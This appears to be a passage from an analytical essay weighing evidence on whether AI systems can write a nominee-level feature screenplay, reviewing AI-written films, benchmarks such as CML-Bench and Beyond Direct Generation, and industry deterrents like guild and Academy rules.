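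The search for borrowed plots must cover the human scripts too, since human writers also repeat one another. The script reviewer Scriptshadow found two Black List scripts with almost the same premise, a woman sent to a remote outpost where mysterious events begin, and complained that near-identical ideas sometimes appear in the same year. A copied sequence of scenes should disqualify an AI script, but a shared premise shouldn't if it wouldn't disqualify a human one.

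### Judging a film by its script

A skeptic could object that no one can know whether a script is good until it is filmed. Some scenes that seem thin on paper work beautifully on screen, and some elegant dialogue fails when an actor says it.

The film industry judges scripts before there is a film. Producers read them to decide what to buy, and both the Black List and the Nicholl depend on readers. These judgments are fallible. Goetzmann, Pons-Sanz and Ravid (2004) studied screenplay sales in *Soft Information, Hard Shell* and noted that script quality is difficult to estimate without subjective evaluation. Judging a film would also be subjective, and the film would include other people's creative work, which the bet's limit on human involvement is meant to keep out. Making one would also take far longer than the few months the judges are likely to have.

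It is therefore better to test the written screenplay than a finished film. If the result is close, the judges could have the same actors read the best AI script and a nominee-level script aloud to a new group of readers. This would reveal dialogue that doesn't work when spoken, and it would cost far less than making a film.

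## What AI-written screenplays have shown so far

No AI-written feature script had won wide acclaim by December 2026. The most useful evidence would be a blind test of complete AI screenplays against nominee-level ones, but no one appears to have published such a test. The existing evidence consists of a few AI scripts written for films, one public contest, and several studies of scenes and excerpts.

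### Early scripts and a contest

*Sunspring* (2016) was an early attempt at an AI-written screenplay. The filmmaker Oscar Sharp and his friend Ross Goodwin, a technologist, fed hundreds of science-fiction scripts to an AI that Goodwin had built. According to Time Out, they turned the resulting screenplay into a nine-minute short and showed it at a London festival. The audience saw a finished film, with actors and a director, so its reaction was only partly a judgment of the script.

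In *How we got hired to create an AI-generated feature film screenplay*, Follows describes a stricter experiment from the era of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. He and a particle physicist, Eliel Camargo Molina, had a deal with a Hollywood producer for a feature script at union rates. Their code prompted the AI to invent an idea, develop it, give itself notes and act on them. No human chose, edited or commented on anything. This is about as close as anyone has come to meeting the bet's condition on human involvement, but the deal kept the script confidential, so the experiment offers no public evidence of quality.

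*The Last Screenwriter* (2024), a feature by the Swiss director Peter Luisi, has a public script and an unusually good record of how it was written. In *The Screenplay*, the film's makers say their only creative input as writers was a one-sentence premise about a screenwriter who realizes that AI writes better than he does. ChatGPT supplied the plot, the characters, an outline and then each scene. The script was too short, so the makers asked three more times for an outline, and also for extra scenes and twists. They then chose among the scenes and shortened them, but didn't rearrange anything. They also published screenshots of the exchanges.

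The makers argue that selecting and shortening is a director's or editor's job and deserves no writing credit. They may be right about the credit, but the bet restricts human involvement, and deciding which scenes to keep is a large part of making a script good. *The Last Screenwriter* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union case study, reports that Luisi began the project expecting clichés, one-dimensional characters and a plot full of holes.

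In the No Film School contest, Hellerman and his two opponents each had to produce ten pages from the same premise, which Google's Gemini had generated. Each poll drew about 500 votes, some of which may have come from fake accounts. Voters preferred Hellerman's pages, but more of them took his for the AI entry, and they split about evenly over which script they would keep reading. The results suggest that readers are bad at guessing authorship, but they provide almost no evidence of what AI can write alone, because Hellerman's opponents, both professional writers, had rewritten the AI's pages.

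### Excerpts from classic films

In October 2025, Zheng, Song and colleagues (2025) published CML-Bench, an automatic test of script quality. They chose 100 highly rated films and had a language model pick a passage of 15 to 20 scenes from each screenplay. The passages average about 6,000 tokens, a fifth of a full-length script. An AI then summarized each passage in roughly 200 tokens, and eleven models wrote new versions from the summaries.

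Zheng and colleagues describe eight measures in their introduction and report nine in their results:

- **Dialogue:** whether neighboring lines stay on related topics, how concentrated the topics are, and how varied the creative language is.
- **Character:** how steady each character's emotions are, how distinctive and consistent the voices are, and whether actions match stated intentions.
- **Plot:** how closely each event relates to the next (two measures), and how varied the storytelling devices are.

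Most of these measures convert pieces of text into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then calculate how similar the lists are. The measure of emotional steadiness is simpler. It labels each of a character's lines −1, 0 or +1 for negative, neutral or positive emotion, takes the average change from one line to the next, divides by 2 and subtracts the result from 1. A character with two lines, one joyful and one grieving, scores 0, and a character whose lines all have the same label scores 1. Drama depends on changes of feeling, so a high score isn't always good.

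The models scored very poorly when they were simply asked for a script. OpenAI's o3-mini got zero on seven of the nine measures. The main reason was formatting, because the scoring program couldn't find scenes or dialogue in the text. When the researchers gave the models detailed instructions and an example of the format, o3-mini's score for related dialogue rose from 0 to 0.89, just above the 0.85 of the classic scripts. The score rose mostly because the program could now read the text.

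Ten people experienced in assessing stories also rated passages based on five of the films, on a scale from 0 to 5. The classic scripts averaged 3.00 for dialogue, 2.66 for character and 3.33 for plot. When given the detailed instructions, all eleven models scored higher than the classic scripts on dialogue and character, and nine scored higher on plot.

These ratings don't establish that 2025 models wrote better than the screenwriters of classic films. The models worked from summaries of the human passages, so they got their plots from the films they were compared with. A passage cut from the middle of a film also loses the earlier scenes that give it meaning, while an AI passage written from a summary can be self-contained. And if classic films score only about 3 out of 5, the ratings probably miss much of what makes them classics.

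In one example from the researchers' preliminary analysis, an AI judge gave zero for plot to an exchange in *Dumb and Dumberer* in which the two dim-witted heroes discuss whether one of their mothers is the tooth fairy. The joke is that they treat the tooth fairy as real, but the judge objected to this, and it mistook the characters, who are in high school, for adults.

### Television scenes scored by professionals

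*Beyond Direct Generation*, also from October 2025, is better evidence because experienced screenwriters did the scoring. The researchers, mostly at Alibaba, suspected that AI writes poor scripts partly because it has to invent a story and follow a strict format at the same time, so they separated the two tasks. Their system first plans a scene and writes it as prose, limited to what an audience could see or hear. For instance, it shows a man's regret by having him stare at a cracked photograph with his jaw tight. A second model then converts the prose into a script.

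To make training data, the researchers took scenes from more than 200 television series and used AI to write the outlines a writer might have started with. People corrected these outlines, and a stronger model expanded them into prose. The researchers trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen model first on about 30 billion tokens of novels and screenplays, then on 50,000 of these samples.

The screenwriters then scored the 32 scenes, which came from four series, without knowing who or what had written them:

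| Writer | Average score out of 12 | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-72B-Chat | 3.43 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.69 | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.95 | 12.5% |
| Two-stage system | 8.06 | 75% |
| Human screenwriters | 9.75 | Not included |

The paper's headline win rate of 75% is against other AI models. The four shares add up to 100%, so the human scenes were not included. The other headline figure, 82.7% of human-level performance, is the AI scenes' score of 8.06 divided by the human scenes' 9.75. By that method, even the lowest possible score of 1 would be about 10% of human level. The scale's verbal labels are more informative, with the AI scenes averaging "good" and the human scenes "excellent". The researchers recommended their system's output as a first draft for professionals to refine.

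"Excellent" here means excellent for a scene of series television, and it's unclear how an Oscar-nominated screenplay would score on the same scale. The AI also had less to do than the screenplay task requires. It was given an outline of each scene, the story so far and profiles of the characters, and sometimes an instruction such as to end on a cliffhanger. Under the bet, a human who supplied all that would have done much of the writing. Single scenes also can't show whether an AI could have planned the story, or whether an ending 100 pages later would work.

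### Newer tests

By the end of 2025, formatting was no longer an obstacle for AI models. *DramaBench* (2025) had models including GPT-5.2 continue unfinished scripts. They made almost no format errors, and only about 1% of their dialogue was out of character. Characters were perfectly consistent in 87.1% of the continuations, and the rest included occasional severe failures.

Occasional failures matter more in a feature. If a feature took ten such stretches, and each had an independent 87.1% chance of perfect consistency, only about 25% of features would have no lapses (0.871¹⁰). A system that rereads and corrects its work could do much better, but a test of single continuations can't measure that. *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (2026) still tests models on continuing scripts.

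Tests of complete scripts are rarer, and none is close to what the bet requires. In July 2026 Li and colleagues generated whole short-drama screenplays from story outlines, using a system that had practiced on 20 stories by professionals. They worked with short-drama professionals to design measures for that format, which has very different requirements from a feature film. *RARE* (2026) surveys earlier work and cites one case of professionals judging complete scripts, a 2023 evaluation of a system called Dramatron. Those professionals were writing with the AI, so the evaluation wasn't blind and didn't test AI alone.

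The most encouraging result comes from prose fiction. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that expert readers initially preferred human writing. After the researchers trained a model further on one famous author's complete works, those readers preferred its passages to human imitations of that author. Ordinary chatbot prose may therefore be a poor guide to what a specially trained model can do. But the passages were at most 450 words, about 2% of a screenplay, and imitating a known author is easier than finding an original voice.

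### *Gods Don't Give Gifts* has a human writer

*Gods Don't Give Gifts*, the most prominent AI film of 2026, had a human screenwriter, so it is not evidence about AI screenwriting. The science-fiction anthology from Fable Studio opened in Los Angeles on 4 December. Generative AI made every image, and about 31 people worked on the film, according to Inquisitr's *Fable Studios' AI film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts'* (2026). El Khyat reported that the director, Zack London, known on YouTube as Gossip Goblin, wrote the screenplay. Cartoon Contender's *Gods Don't Give Gifts* (2026) also described the story as "reportedly human-scripted".

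The team also entered the film for the Adapted Screenplay Oscar. That category now requires a human author, so they are evidently presenting the script as London's own, and critics who praise or pan the writing will be judging his work.

The dispute with the Academy is about the film's images. The Academy's rules define animation as movement created "by any human means", and its Animation Branch decided that the film didn't qualify, according to an IndieWire report cited in Cartoon Contender's *2027 Oscars* (2026). The film is not among the 38 titles in the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *99th Academy Awards Eligible for Consideration in the Animated Feature Film Category* (2026). Fable plans to appeal. It has some reason for hope because the Academy once reversed a similar decision about Richard Linklater's *Apollo 10½*, which the branch had rejected for its use of live action.

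### Is AI not good enough yet?

There may be no acclaimed AI script because AI can't write one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Writing a screenplay is a very open-ended task.

The way companies train AI helps explain the gap. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. In a simple version, each attempt changes the model in proportion to how far its score is above or below the average. If the scores are wrong, training can make worse attempts more likely.

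A program can check a formal proof quickly and almost without error. Checking a million attempts at one second each takes about 12 days on one machine. Human readers spending two hours on each of a million screenplays would need about 1,000 working years. Each reader's score would also cover all 120 pages without showing which scene went wrong.

AI judges are much cheaper than human readers, but their scores for the same script can vary widely from run to run. If repeated scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point, the judge would need to score each of two drafts about 32 times to detect a half-point difference in their true quality. At that number, two standard errors of the difference equal half a point (2 × √(2/32) = 0.5). Averaging doesn't help if the judge consistently favors worse scripts. Li and colleagues instead used measures that are easier to define, such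 as the number of plot conflicts relative to a script's length, but a model can add conflicts without improving the story.

*RARE* changes the scoring criteria as training goes on and uses script generation as one of its test cases. This approach may narrow the gap, but nobody has yet shown that it leads to excellent feature scripts.

The blind scores in *Beyond Direct Generation* support the ability explanation, because union rules and awards had no influence on them and the human scenes still won by 1.69 points. But the study also gives reason to doubt that the limit is fixed. The researchers' specially trained Qwen model scored 5.13 when it wrote scripts in one step and 8.06 with the two-stage method and its training data. The better procedure added almost three points, which is more than the remaining gap to the human writers. The general models in the study date from 2025, and it is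 unknown how the much stronger ones released since then would score.

### Has anyone had a good reason to try?

The other explanation is that AI might be able to write an Oscar-caliber screenplay, but hardly anyone with the money and skill to test this has a reason to do so.

Under the Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the studios, AI text did not count as literary material. Studios could not force writers to use AI and had to disclose any AI text they gave them. The writer would still get the pay and the credit, so starting from an AI draft saved less money than it might seem to, and any success would officially be a human's. The contract's term ended on 1 May 2026. Whatever the later terms, a Guild contract binds only the companies that sign it, so it doesn't stop hobbyists or independent producers who haven't signed from using AI.

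Awards are another deterrent, since the Academy's human-authored rule makes an openly AI-written script ineligible for an Oscar. Using AI can also damage a film's reputation. The Prince Charles Cinema in London cancelled the premiere of *The Last Screenwriter* after complaints from the public. We Got This Covered's *'It's Not Film-Making, It's Film-Generating'* quotes a critic on social media in its headline. The film had a budget of $850,000, according to MDWiki's *The Last Screenwriter*, and its makers released it for free. Two years later, Cheng (2026), in *AI Film 'Gods Don't Give Gifts' Hopes to Tap YouTube Following*, reported that critics still called most AI content slop and that younger audiences strongly resisted even the idea of AI films.

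These deterrents are real, but they haven't stopped everyone. Luisi made his film anyway, and a producer paid union rates for the script that Follows describes. Fable is releasing a film that advertises its use of AI and is campaigning for Oscars with it. Fable chose a human writer, but the Academy's rule gave it a good reason to do so whatever it thought of AI's writing.

The opportunity explanation also accounts much better for missing films than for missing scripts. Anyone can generate a screenplay and post it online without involving a studio, a union or the Academy. If generating one were enough to get a nominee-level script, somebody would probably have done it by now. But such a script might have gone unnoticed, because few people read unproduced screenplays by strangers, and an AI label would put many of them off. A writer who sold an AI script would have good reason to hide its origin,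 and the script would then pass as a human success.

How much the lack of a known success should count against AI depends on how likely one would be if AI had the ability. Someone might think there is a 50% chance that AI can already write nominee-level scripts. If that ability would have had an 80% chance of producing a publicly acknowledged success by now, the lack of one should lower their estimate to about 17%. If the chance was only 20%, their estimate should fall only to about 44%. The 20% figure seems more realistic, because there are few readers and many reasons for secrecy. The lack of a known success is therefore weak evidence about ability, and the bet doesn't count a task as failed just because nobody has tried it. The blind scores for television scenes are stronger evidence against AI, but they are more than a year old.
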